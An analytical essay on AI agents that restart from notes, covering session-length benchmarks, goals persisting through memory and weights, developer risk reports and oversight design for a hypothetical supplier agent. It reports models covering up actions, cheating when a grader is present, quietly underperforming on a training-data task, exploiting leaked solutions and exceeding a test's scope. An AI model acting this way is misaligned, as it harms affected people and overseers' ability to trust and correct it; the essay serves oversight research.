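Resets seem to help some models much more than others. In its work on long software builds, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work early as its context filled up. Compaction did not solve this, so Anthropic switched to full resets with a handoff file. The problem largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" for that model.

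Yet Opus 4.7, a later model, idled on the island until the MIT group reset it. The difference may come from the type of work. A software build has a specification and an obvious next feature, while an agent with no assignment can run out of things to do. The supplier agent spends most of its time waiting for replies, so it is more like the island agents than a coding agent. This explanation is a guess, since neither group published a measured comparison of the two arrangements.

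Anthropic's experience also gives owners a reason to retest their harness when they change models, because the new model may not need resets to stay on task. Each reset takes time and tokens, and the handoff file can omit something, such as a constraint.

### Direct comparisons on the same tasks

The closest controlled comparison is *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), which ran each task from two existing benchmarks both in a fresh session and as part of a long one. In GAIA2, an agent handles email, contacts and calendars on a simulated phone, with up to 20 tasks in a long session. In SWE-Bench Pro, it fixes up to 40 problems in the same software project. The tasks and grading stayed the same, so any difference came from what the agent carried over.

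The effect of long sessions on average success depended on the model. On average, GPT-5.4 stayed within 0.3 percentage points of its results in fresh sessions and Claude Opus 4.6 within 1.7, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. But long sessions made the results less repeatable. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4's average barely changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

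In long sessions, all three models also wrote 20% to 60% less text per task. On GAIA2 this began with the second task, long before the context was full. The models reused what they had learned about a project, which saved effort, but also reused assumptions without checking them. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, and used it again on later tasks that needed the complete list. Runs with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had everything, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

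When Froger and colleagues extended the context window on SWE-Bench Pro to a million tokens, the agents kept far more of their history, but all three models fell further behind their results in fresh sessions. GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1. Keeping more history therefore does not guarantee steady performance. With the normal window, DeepSeek's effort rose again for two tasks after each summary, but its success rate did not recover.

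In an early trial, a single discovery redirected a whole session. A configuration mistake had left the official solutions in the software project's history. In the long session, agents learned to look them up and by the third task were succeeding every time. This never happened in fresh sessions, because each reset erased the discovery. If a periodic agent had written "solutions are in the project history" in its notes, the shortcut would presumably have survived the resets.

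Training can reduce the performance lost in long sessions. A smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, lost 20.2 points in long sessions on SWE-Bench Pro. Further training on separate tasks left the gap at 21.9 points, but training on the same tasks within long sessions reduced it to 6.0. Most of that improvement came from training with a long history already in the context. Part of the difference between continuous and periodic agents may therefore come from the kind of session their models were trained on.

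The main limitation of this comparison for periodic agents is that the fresh sessions carried no notes. Each task was also self-contained, so the agents never had to keep a goal from one session to the next. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) has the same limitation, because it compared one session for a whole set of tasks with a new session for each task.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, came closer to dividing a single job. Their agents wrote programs to control robots, either in one long session or in three short ones that each started from nothing and together lasted as long. Only the best of the three short attempts counted. The outcome depended mainly on how soon a model first succeeded. In the hardest set of tasks, the long session lasted two hours and the short ones 40 minutes each. Two models typically had their first success within 40 minutes, and they did slightly better with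 three short attempts, by 1.6 and 2.8 points. The other three models needed about an hour or more, and they lost between 5 and 24 points when the time was split.

The short attempts shared no notes, so this measures how much an agent loses when it restarts without memory. *SEAR* separately tested a library of skills and written memories that agents carried from one task to the next. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one written by another model. Stored experience can help or hurt the same agent, depending on what the library contains.

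In *LoopsBench*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the loops that keep coding agents working, using 112 large software projects with many dependent parts. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 17% of the projects in a single stretch of work and 25% when an outer loop made it continue. But under every type of loop they examined, agents sometimes broke parts of the software that had been working.

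None of these experiments compares an unbroken run of one long assignment with a series of runs in which the same model restarts from its own notes. The stock-trading test could be adapted to do this. One group of agents would run without a break. A second would restart at every step with only the goal and the current portfolio, and a third would restart the same way but also receive its own notes. Comparing the first and third groups would show which arrangement keeps agents to their goal more steadily, and comparing the second and third would show whether the notes help agents keep to the goal or pass drift from one run to the next. By a standard calculation, telling a 5% drift rate from a 10% one with 80% reliability would take about 430 runs in each group, while the trading studies used 10 or 20.

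## Goals that nobody assigned

The goals discussed so far came from a person and reached the model as text. An agent can also work towards something nobody asked for, either because training gave the model a lasting preference or because an earlier run wrote down a conclusion that later runs act on. A preference from training is part of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is present at every wake-up, even without memory. A conclusion in the notes affects a later run only if that run reads it.

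### Dispositions in the weights

A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Anthropic described one in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model sometimes took excessive measures to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases it appeared to cover up what it had done. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, which had not yet received some of Anthropic's most effective training. Another difficult task could bring out the same behaviour even if the model did not remember the earlier incident.

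In a simulated business competition run by the testing company Andon Labs, an early version was also much more aggressive than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though all three were told to maximise profits. If the supplier agent ran on a model like that, it might press the supplier too hard in every round of talks, even if its notes contained no instruction to do so.

The agent may have a disposition that shows only in some contexts, so the same disposition can produce opposite behaviour in two runs. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward. When something in the context suggested a grader, the model more often did whatever would raise its score, including cheating in ways it had not practised in training. Otherwise, it still seemed to behave mostly as its developers intended.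 In one coding test it cheated much less after learning that the test was about cheating, often reasoning that the evaluation called for honest work.

Some dispositions make an agent do less than its users want. According to thezvi, Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones. Anthropic discovered this only three days later, when someone read the notebook from the work. thezvi finds the reluctance understandable but agrees that Claude should have refused openly.

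### When an unassigned goal needs a record

A disposition can have large effects without any plan. Suppose the supplier agent also orders tape and labels, and its model slightly favors large, well-known firms. When two quotes are equally good, it picks the larger firm 60% of the time. Over 200 such orders, the larger firms would get about 120 and the smaller ones about 80. This pattern doesn't depend on information from earlier runs, so deleting the notes after the hundredth order would not change the expected split in the next hundred.

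A *sustained project* is different because each step builds on earlier ones. Suppose one run decides, without being asked, that the company would be better off relying on a single packaging supplier. To arrange this, the agent would have to persuade the manager to drop the competitor from the approved list, let a backup contract lapse, and then negotiate an exclusive deal. A later run can continue the project only if it knows the aim and which steps are done.

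Some illustrative figures show how much the record matters. Suppose that, without notes, each run picks at random from ten equally attractive ways to improve purchasing. The chance that the next four runs all pick the same one as the first is (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If the notes name the project and each run has a 90% chance of following them, the chance rises to 0.9⁴, or 66%. Even without notes, the agent might infer the project from its effects, such as the competitor's absence from the list. If each run did so half the time, the chance would be about 6%.

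An experimenter could tell a disposition from a project by changing the notes and the model separately.

| Change between two runs | Preference for large firms | Project to rely on one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody deletes the notes | Continues | Probably stops, unless the agent can infer it from earlier steps |
| The owner installs a different model and keeps the notes | Stops, unless the new model has the same preference | Can continue |

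An agent's notes and its model's weights can together sustain a goal. If the weights favor the same plan whenever the model reads the same files, a run without notes may produce that plan again. Deleting the notes would then delay the project without ending it.

### Herd's argument about remembered conclusions

An agent might also acquire a goal while it works. Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that remembering its conclusions can change what an agent effectively pursues, even if its weights and stated values stay the same.

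Herd argues that developers have good economic reason to let agents store what they work out. A person who could not form new memories could follow written instructions but would be hard to employ, because most jobs have details that people learn by doing them. Most of the lessons an agent stores only help it reach its existing goals, but a few change how it interprets those goals.

Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. Likewise, an agent that values being helpful, harmless and honest to people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people. Once it stores that belief, it will apply the same values very differently.

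The supplier agent could make a smaller change of this kind. After a late delivery, one run might write, "What the company really needs is a dependable supply." A later run could read this and start looking for warehouse space, and another could ask for quotes on a second year's stock. Each step would make sense given the note, but the manager asked only for a contract at no more than $50,000 a year. This agent would have reached its new goal by reasoning, unlike the drifting agents in the stock-trading tests.

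Herd thinks it is hard to block such conclusions without also blocking useful learning. It would be harder still if developers stored memories by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on what it has learned. Deleting a file removes the conclusion stored in it, but fine-tuning could turn that conclusion into a disposition that doesn't depend on a file.

Herd also proposes that an agent's values could settle into a stable form through "value crystallization". An agent that reflects on its beliefs and values may notice conflicts, resolve them and remember the result. Over time its values could become more consistent, until further reflection no longer changes them. Herd thinks this could turn out well or badly. The outcome might depend on the order in which the agent meets particular problems, or it might be predictable from the model's starting state.

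### How precedents could settle

A simple model shows how values could become stable and still be hard to predict. Suppose the supplier agent often chooses between a cheaper quote and a more reliable firm, and records each choice as a precedent. It starts with one precedent for each side. In each new case, its chance of choosing the more reliable firm equals the share of its precedents that favour reliability.

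The agent starts with one precedent for reliability and one for the alternative, so it is equally likely to choose either. If it chooses reliability, two of its three precedents are now for reliability, and the chance of choosing it again is two-thirds. Each new precedent changes the share of precedents for reliability less than the one before, and after a thousand cases a single choice can change it by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles, but in this model, which mathematicians call a Pólya urn, it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Two copies of the same agent could end up with firm and opposite habits because of a few early choices.

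Training could hold the agent closer to its starting point. If its initial dispositions carried as much weight as 50 precedents for each side, the share would settle between about 40% and 60% in roughly 95% of cases. So the outcome depends heavily on how much weight the agent gives its own notes relative to what it learned in training. This calculation leaves out reflection, which in Herd's account would push the agent towards consistency, and assumes that the agent keeps and reads every precedent.

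### Objections and later tests

One objection is that memory had changed little in the products people could already use. In a comment on Herd's essay, gwern reported no clear, large benefit from ChatGPT's new ability to draw on a user's earlier conversations. The feature seemed to retrieve a few passages, so the model either knew something from another session or didn't. But another commenter, Raphael Roche, had the impression that the model became more intelligent and came to share Roche's values as the memory file filled up. Neither comment reports a controlled test, and both concern memories of a user more than conclusions an agent reached during its own work.

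Herd also acknowledged that agents in April 2025 were not yet competent enough to direct their own memories. This is less true of the periodic agents of 2026, which routinely decide what to write in their notes. Herd's examples of changing values were weak, too. They included reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and of groups of models that talked to one another until they made radical statements. Herd had not studied these reports closely or reproduced them.

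A later run also doesn't have to believe its notes. It has the same training as the run that wrote them, and if the harness reloads the manager's original assignment too, the run can notice that warehouse space was never part of the job. Repeatedly rewriting the notes could also distort a conclusion before it becomes established.

Research from Anthropic's 2025 Fellows Program gives some support to the idea that agents may become inconsistent instead of settling on a wrong goal. According to The Biggish, the researchers divided models' errors into systematic and random parts, and the random part became the larger one as tasks got harder and reasoning got longer. But the researchers measured errors on tasks, and an agent that keeps rereading one mistaken conclusion could still repeat the same mistake.

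Later experiments support parts of Herd's argument. The study of tool use with biased memories found that an agent's memories can change what it does, and the island experiment found that a false belief in an agent's notes can hold it back for many sessions. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that an unwanted goal can pass through memory to a later run that was never assigned it.

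None of these results shows that an agent's values will crystallise. Herd suggested placing agents with memory in simple text-based worlds, where they would not need to be very capable, and studying how their beliefs and values change. To test crystallisation, researchers could ask many copies of an agent the same questions about values after each session. If values crystallise, each copy's answers should change less and less. If the order of events matters, copies that started out the same should settle on different answers.

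### What developers report about consistency across contexts

AI developers examine a related question when they assess *misalignment*, which broadly means that a model pursues something its developers or users would not endorse. In its April report, Anthropic distinguishes two forms. A model with *coherent* misalignment acts as a broadly consistent agent whose bad aims influence most of what it does. With *context-dependent* misalignment, only certain inputs bring out the bad aims, and the model may be safe otherwise.

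A coherently misaligned model could pursue a project across several runs, taking a small action in one context to make a larger one possible later. A model that is misaligned only in some contexts could do this only if its first misaligned run had a lot of control over what later contexts contained, or if the same trigger reliably appeared in many of them. An agent woken at intervals could meet either condition, because it writes notes for its later runs and its harness loads much the same instructions every time.

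Anthropic has repeatedly judged that its own models are unlikely to have coherent dangerous goals. In October 2025, it was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had none. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, also reported no such goals and only limited context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic took the same view in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which was reviewed by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic argued that its training methods were relatively unlikely to produce such goals and that its tests had found no evidence of them.

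In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no significant coherent misaligned goals either. It still thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, partly because staff used it more widely and with less human involvement. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It said it changed the rating because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, not because it had found a consistent hidden goal.

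A model could have a consistent goal and hide it, so Anthropic also tested how well its models can conceal things. No recent model reliably kept a password secret through long conversations with an investigator. Anthropic also tested whether models could take a harmless action at a specified low rate across separate contexts, which would allow a kind of coordination without shared notes. Some managed it when the prompt supplied an obvious source of randomness, but in more realistic settings all tended to stop taking the action altogether. The concealment tests gave Anthropic only moderate confidence, because they did not closely match the situations of greatest concern and a model might have done badly on purpose.

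Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition in Mythos Preview, some bad behaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions, increased modestly, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on monitoring real use by its own staff, though this covers fewer extreme situations than deliberate tests do.

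Confidence in a new model also depends on how closely it resembles older ones. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) points out that Opus 4.6 was trained and behaved similarly to widely used earlier models that had shown no signs of intentional misbehaviour. That reasoning weakens as training methods change and does not apply to other companies' models.

thezvi doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the more widespread kind, since the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or an unusual chance to gain a lot. Such a trigger might rarely appear in tests but could appear when the stakes are highest. thezvi also questions whether Anthropic would notice. In 141,006 cases, an evaluation had given models unintended access to the internet, and three incidents involved attacks on real websites. Anthropic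 found out only through a large review that events at OpenAI had prompted.

In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations with models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, to look for cases where models pursued their own motivations or complied with harmful requests. A simulation designed to bring out such behaviour can show that it is possible, but one bad decision in one scenario does not show that the model has the same goal in other scenarios.

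Tests in a single fresh context also cannot reveal a goal that develops through notes. Anthropic has tried its auditing methods on a model whose bad behaviour depended on a memory file used across several contexts, but that behaviour came from deliberate training. To find the kind of change Herd describes, researchers would have to compare an agent's choices at the start of a long job with its choices on the same cases after weeks of its own notes.

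## What this means for oversight and for arguments about AI risk

Much of the writing about AI risk concerns a system that works towards a harmful aim for months or years, gaining money, access or influence along the way. An agent that runs for a few minutes and then stops seems unlikely to do this. The reassuring argument goes as follows:

1. The serious danger from AI agents comes from long-term plans.
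2. A long-term plan requires a goal that lasts as long as the plan.
3. An agent that runs only when something calls it has no lasting goal.
4. Such an agent therefore poses little serious danger.

### Testing the premises

The third premise is true of the model, which retains nothing between calls, but false of the whole system. The supplier agent's goal is in its task record, which the harness loads every 30 minutes. A continuous agent also consists of separate calls, so if separate calls ruled out lasting goals, an agent that negotiated for three weeks without a break would not have one either. Deleting the record would not make the premise true, because a preference learned in training would still be in the model's weights, which every call uses.

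The second premise is partly right, because a plan with many steps needs something to connect them, such as notes, a stable disposition or traces of earlier work. But the length of a run does not limit how far into the future an agent's goal can extend, since an agent could sign a ten-year contract in four minutes.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines goals of this kind, called *beyond-episode goals*. An episode is the period over which training rewards or penalises the results of a model's behaviour, and a beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after that period. Carlsmith describes two ways a model could acquire one. The goal could arise by itself, because a goal without a time limit can produce the same good behaviour during an episode as one with a limit. Training could also favour it, because a model with a goal for the future may have a reason to score well now.

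Suppose training rewarded a purchasing model for low prices at the end of each day. A model that learned to keep each day's costs low might behave the same in training as one that learned to keep costs low indefinitely. Only the second would have a reason to give up a discount today for a better position next year, and waking it every half hour would not change that. Besides a long-range goal, Carlsmith's main worry also requires the model to understand its situation and to perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. Carlsmith gave a subjective estimate of about 25% for the chance of this in goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to do it and are trained with standard methods.

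The first premise leaves out harm that an agent does within a single assignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

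The model had an ordinary short-term assignment and did not need a goal that outlasted the test to cause these effects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to poor operational security. It also identifies motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as problems with the models. The model would presumably have done less harm with its safeguards on and no open internet access, so the one-in-five rate does not apply to everyday use.

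Developers do not rely on intermittent running to argue that their models are safe. For example, Anthropic based the case in its August 2026 risk report on eight claims, none of which is that its models stop between tasks. The claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent milder kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

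### Tools, services and goals in plain language

A stronger version of the reassuring argument is based on who acts rather than how long the system runs. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which criticised what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but has no "utility" to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out.

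By this test, the supplier agent is an agent because it sends the offers itself. A system that drafted offers for the purchasing manager to send would be a tool, even if it ran continuously. In its reply, the institute treated the objection as mistaken but conceded that nobody there had yet answered it clearly in writing.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by gwern, argues that systems confined to advice will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act and learn from the results. Keeping a person involved also takes time, and how much depends partly on the agent's schedule. If the manager spent two minutes checking each of the supplier agent's 1,008 runs, the checks would take almost 34 hours, and the manager would soon let the agent send its own emails. If the agent woke only for relevant emails, a daily check and a final alarm, it would run 34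 times and the checks would take just over an hour.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that good advice can turn a tool into an agent. Suppose the manager asks a planning tool for the cheapest way to handle all the company's purchasing. The tool is one of the resources the manager controls, so the best plan may be to let it place the orders. The tool can become an agent this way without any desire for power, as long as it gives good advice and the manager accepts it.

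*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven, and that developers build agents because customers want them. As it predicted, developers have built agents that act on their users' behalf, including Codex, Claude Code and Paperclip. But a company can still choose which kinds of action to delegate. It could let an agent answer routine emails and have a person sign every contract.

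Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes a different case for limited systems. It argues that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a limited task with limited resources and time, instead of one agent with broad aims. A single wake-up looks like such a service, but a limit on each run does not limit the series. If the supplier agent were allowed to spend $50,000 per run and nothing tracked the total, it could spend $50.4 million in three weeks. The limits have to cover the whole assignment, which requires a record outside the individual run. Drexler also does not dismiss the danger from agents, and in a passage that appears in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he calls the importance of such concerns "assumed, not debated".

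Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini come closest to describing a periodic agent in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They consider agents that store their beliefs, goals and plans in memory as ordinary sentences, and argue that this eases three familiar problems. Developers don't have to express a goal as a mathematical reward, which is easy to get wrong. The agent is less likely to learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training, and people can read what it is trying to do.

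The supplier agent's goal, "Renew the contract for no more than $50,000 a year", is much easier to write, check and correct than a formula that rewards good purchasing. But a written goal controls behaviour only as far as the model follows it. Mythos 5 also had a written assignment, and in nine runs it still went beyond what the testers wanted. An overseer can test how much the text controls an agent's behaviour by changing the text and watching whether the behaviour changes.

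### A pause for review

The supplier agent does nothing between runs, so the manager can review what it has done before it acts again. A harness can also pause a continuous agent for review, because it regains control after every model call, but a periodic agent stops regularly as part of its normal operation.

A pause between runs helps oversight only if someone uses it to check the agent's work. If an agent starts automatically every half hour, a manager who reviews its work once a day will find up to 48 runs to check. A stronger rule keeps the agent from starting again until a person approves. Anthropic's risk report distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines behaviour without delaying it, from interventions that block an action. A pause can serve either purpose, depending on whether the harness waits for the reviewer's answer before starting the next run.

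Even a mandatory review after each run can come too late. If the agent signs a contract at 10:33 and stops at 10:35, the company is already bound by the time a manager reviews the run. The check should therefore come before any action that is hard to undo, even in the middle of a run. The agent could finish its other work and leave the contract in a queue for the manager to sign.

How often a person needs to check an agent's runs also depends on how long a problem lasts. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of runs and recognises every problem in them has a 5% chance of catching a mistake that appears in one run and a 64% chance of catching one that appears in 20. Random checks are much better at finding drift that persists across runs than a single bad purchase.

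The length of task a model can handle may be a poor guide for setting the review interval. One common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Zhu and Cai warn that this is not how long an agent can safely go unattended. The test tasks are comparatively clean, and many jobs need a success rate well above 50%.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how uncertain monitoring can be even at a leading developer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently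 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review is not specifically about periodic agents. Still, if the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, the reassurance weakens as models improve, and checks on the agent between runs would have to become more reliable to compensate.

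### A readable record

A periodic agent has to write down what its next run needs, which gives an overseer something to read. But notes that work well as memory can be poor evidence. The supplier agent can leave out details that don't affect its next offer, even though an auditor may need them. Short notes work best for the agent, but shortening them removes the history an overseer would use to find out what went wrong.

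The harness should therefore keep its own log of every tool call, with times and results, and use the agent's notes only as memory. If the notes mention one offer and the log has two, the manager knows that one is missing from the notes. Zhu and Cai likewise argue that verification should compare the actual state of the world with the assignment, instead of asking the model whether it succeeded. For the supplier agent, that means checking the price in the signed contract.

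In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar demand of companies that use advanced models. He wants every meaningful action to leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He also calls visible model reasoning "non-negotiable" but thinks it is not enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. An agent's notes are also model outputs, so they have the same limitation.

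A complete log can be too long for a person to read. A second model could pick out the runs that need attention, but Nadella's essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), warns that a company can end up with one opaque model watching another. Ordinary code can do some checks without a model, such as comparing every order with the spending limit and every recipient with a list of approved contacts.

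### A goal that people can edit

If the company no longer wants the contract, the manager can change the task record, and the next run will start from the new version. This is a clear advantage of restarting from notes, because the new run won't have the earlier work on the old goal in its context unless the notes include it.

However, the manager has to find every copy of the goal. The task record may show the cancellation while the agent's plan still includes "follow up on the two-year offer", and another agent may have a subtask that depends on it. The edit also has no effect on a run that has already loaded the old version. If the agent starts at 10:30 and the manager edits the file at 10:32, the agent could still send an offer at 10:34.

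Anyone else with access to the file can also change the agent's goal by editing it. If the agent can rewrite its own goal, or a colleague can do so by accident, the method the manager uses to correct the agent becomes a weakness. The file needs a named owner, a history of changes and a rule that the agent can read it but not write to it.

### Not waking the agent

An overseer can also leave the agent off. This doesn't require the agent's agreement, because no model is running that could object or misunderstand. But it works only if the overseer controls everything that can start a run. Paperclip has four triggers, so turning off the timer leaves three other ways to start an agent. Stopping an agent also doesn't necessarily withdraw its goal. Claude Code restores an active goal when a user resumes a session, so a paused agent may later continue pursuing it.

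Suppose the manager turns off the supplier agent's timer on Wednesday. Several things could still be active.

| What remains | What could happen | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A run already in progress | The agent sends the offer it is drafting | Stopping the process |
| An email trigger | The supplier's reply starts a new run | Turning off the trigger |
| A scheduled order | The order goes out on Friday without another model call | Cancelling it in the ordering system |
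| Purchasing credentials | Another agent or program uses them | Revoking the credentials |
| An offer the supplier has received | The supplier accepts it | Withdrawing the offer |

Only the first two rows involve the model. The others are effects of earlier runs, and a person who checks only whether the agent is awake would miss them. The manager also has to consider what work will go undone if the agent is stopped. If the old packaging contract expires on Friday, staff may not notice that there is no replacement until the boxes run out.

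Nadella proposes that an authorised person should be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task, "like an emergency brake". A periodic agent needs this too, because the half-hour interval sets when runs start, not how long they last. Nadella recommends treating models as a company treats powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or whom an attacker may compromise even if they mean no harm. The controls must therefore be outside the model. Nadella traces this to a security principle from the 1970s that no program may get around or alter whatever enforces the limits on it.

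A stop button still needs testing, and Zhu and Cai caution that having a takeover button available doesn't prove that control is effective. The manager could stop the supplier agent on an ordinary afternoon, then check whether any emails still went out and whether anyone could finish the negotiation by hand.

### Why weaker persistence is not simply safer

Compaction tends to remove constraints more often than goals, so an agent that forgets can keep pursuing its task without knowing what it must not do. Forgetting therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent safer, even if dangerous plans require lasting goals.

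In the real coding sessions, summaries lost about 6% of instructions on what to build and 37% of prohibitions. If an agent had one of each and the losses were independent, it would keep the goal and lose the prohibition about 35% of the time. Making the agent forget half its goals would lower that chance to 18%, but half its work would go unfinished. Keeping the prohibition in a file that summaries can't alter would lower the chance to zero without making the agent less useful, although the agent could still disobey a rule it had read.

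An agent also needs some persistence to stop properly and clean up after a job ends. If the manager's cancellation disappears from the notes but an old to-do list survives, the agent may start negotiating again. It may also forget to cancel a reservation or to tell the supplier about a mistake.

Menon and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that the risk from deception and manipulation is limited because current agents can't pursue goals steadily over long contexts. Agents that resist drift would lack that limit and might also lack *corrigibility*, meaning they might not accept correction from the people responsible for them.

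Their own stock-trading experiments do not show that steadiness makes a model harder to correct. When the system prompt changed, GPT-5.1, which had resisted drift best, reliably adopted the new goal, while two of the models most prone to drift kept pursuing the old one. The steadiest model seemed to follow its current instructions instead of its past behaviour, which helped it resist pressure and accept a correction. But the test covered only eight models in a simulated investment fund, none of which was trying to deceive anyone, so it does not settle the question.

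The concern is more serious if the steadiness comes from the model's own aims. A model that resists pressure because it follows its manager will stop when the manager tells it to, but one that pursues the outcome for its own sake may resist the manager too. Both could resist a persuasive supplier equally well, so a drift test can't distinguish them if it never withdraws the goal.

### Four design choices

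The supplier agent needs to keep firmly to its constraints and drop its goal when the manager withdraws it. Its owner can do much to achieve both by changing the harness.

The constraints belong in a fixed file that the harness loads at every wake-up, separate from the notes the agent writes. For the supplier agent, the file could contain the $50,000 limit, the ban on contacting competitors, and the name of the person who can change either rule. The harness should also reload it after any compaction, and someone has to add to it each new rule that arrives by email. The most important limits also need to be enforced outside the model. If the ordering system rejects any packaging contract above $50,000 a year, the limit holds even when the agent misreads the file.

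A person should see changes to the agent's memory. Programmers already review changes to code as a list of added and deleted lines, and the harness could show changes to the notes the same way. A manager would probably skim past "checked inbox, no reply" but might notice "the company really needs a second year's stock". If every change needed approval, the manager would soon start clicking without reading. The harness could let routine entries through and hold for approval those that mention money, permissions, new aims or the removal of a rule. It would miss some important changes, so the full history should stay available.

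The agent should not be able to change its own schedule. It may have good reasons to want another wake-up, for example on the day an offer expires, and it could request one, which the harness would grant within limits set by the manager. Those limits should include an end date, a maximum number of runs and a stop command that overrides every timer and trigger. The agent also shouldn't be able to turn off a scheduled review, even when it has nothing to report.

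The agent's permissions should expire. If its purchasing rights last for the full three weeks, and the manager is equally likely to cancel the job at any point but forgets to revoke them, they will remain active for an average of ten and a half days after cancellation. If they expire every 24 hours unless the manager renews them, the average falls to 12 hours. The manager could also withhold them until the agent has a contract ready, then permit only one order with one supplier at one price. The company could lose a good offer if the rights expire while the manager is on holiday, so a second person should be able to renew them. That person needs to read the current task record first, because renewing out of habit gives no more protection than a permission that never ends.
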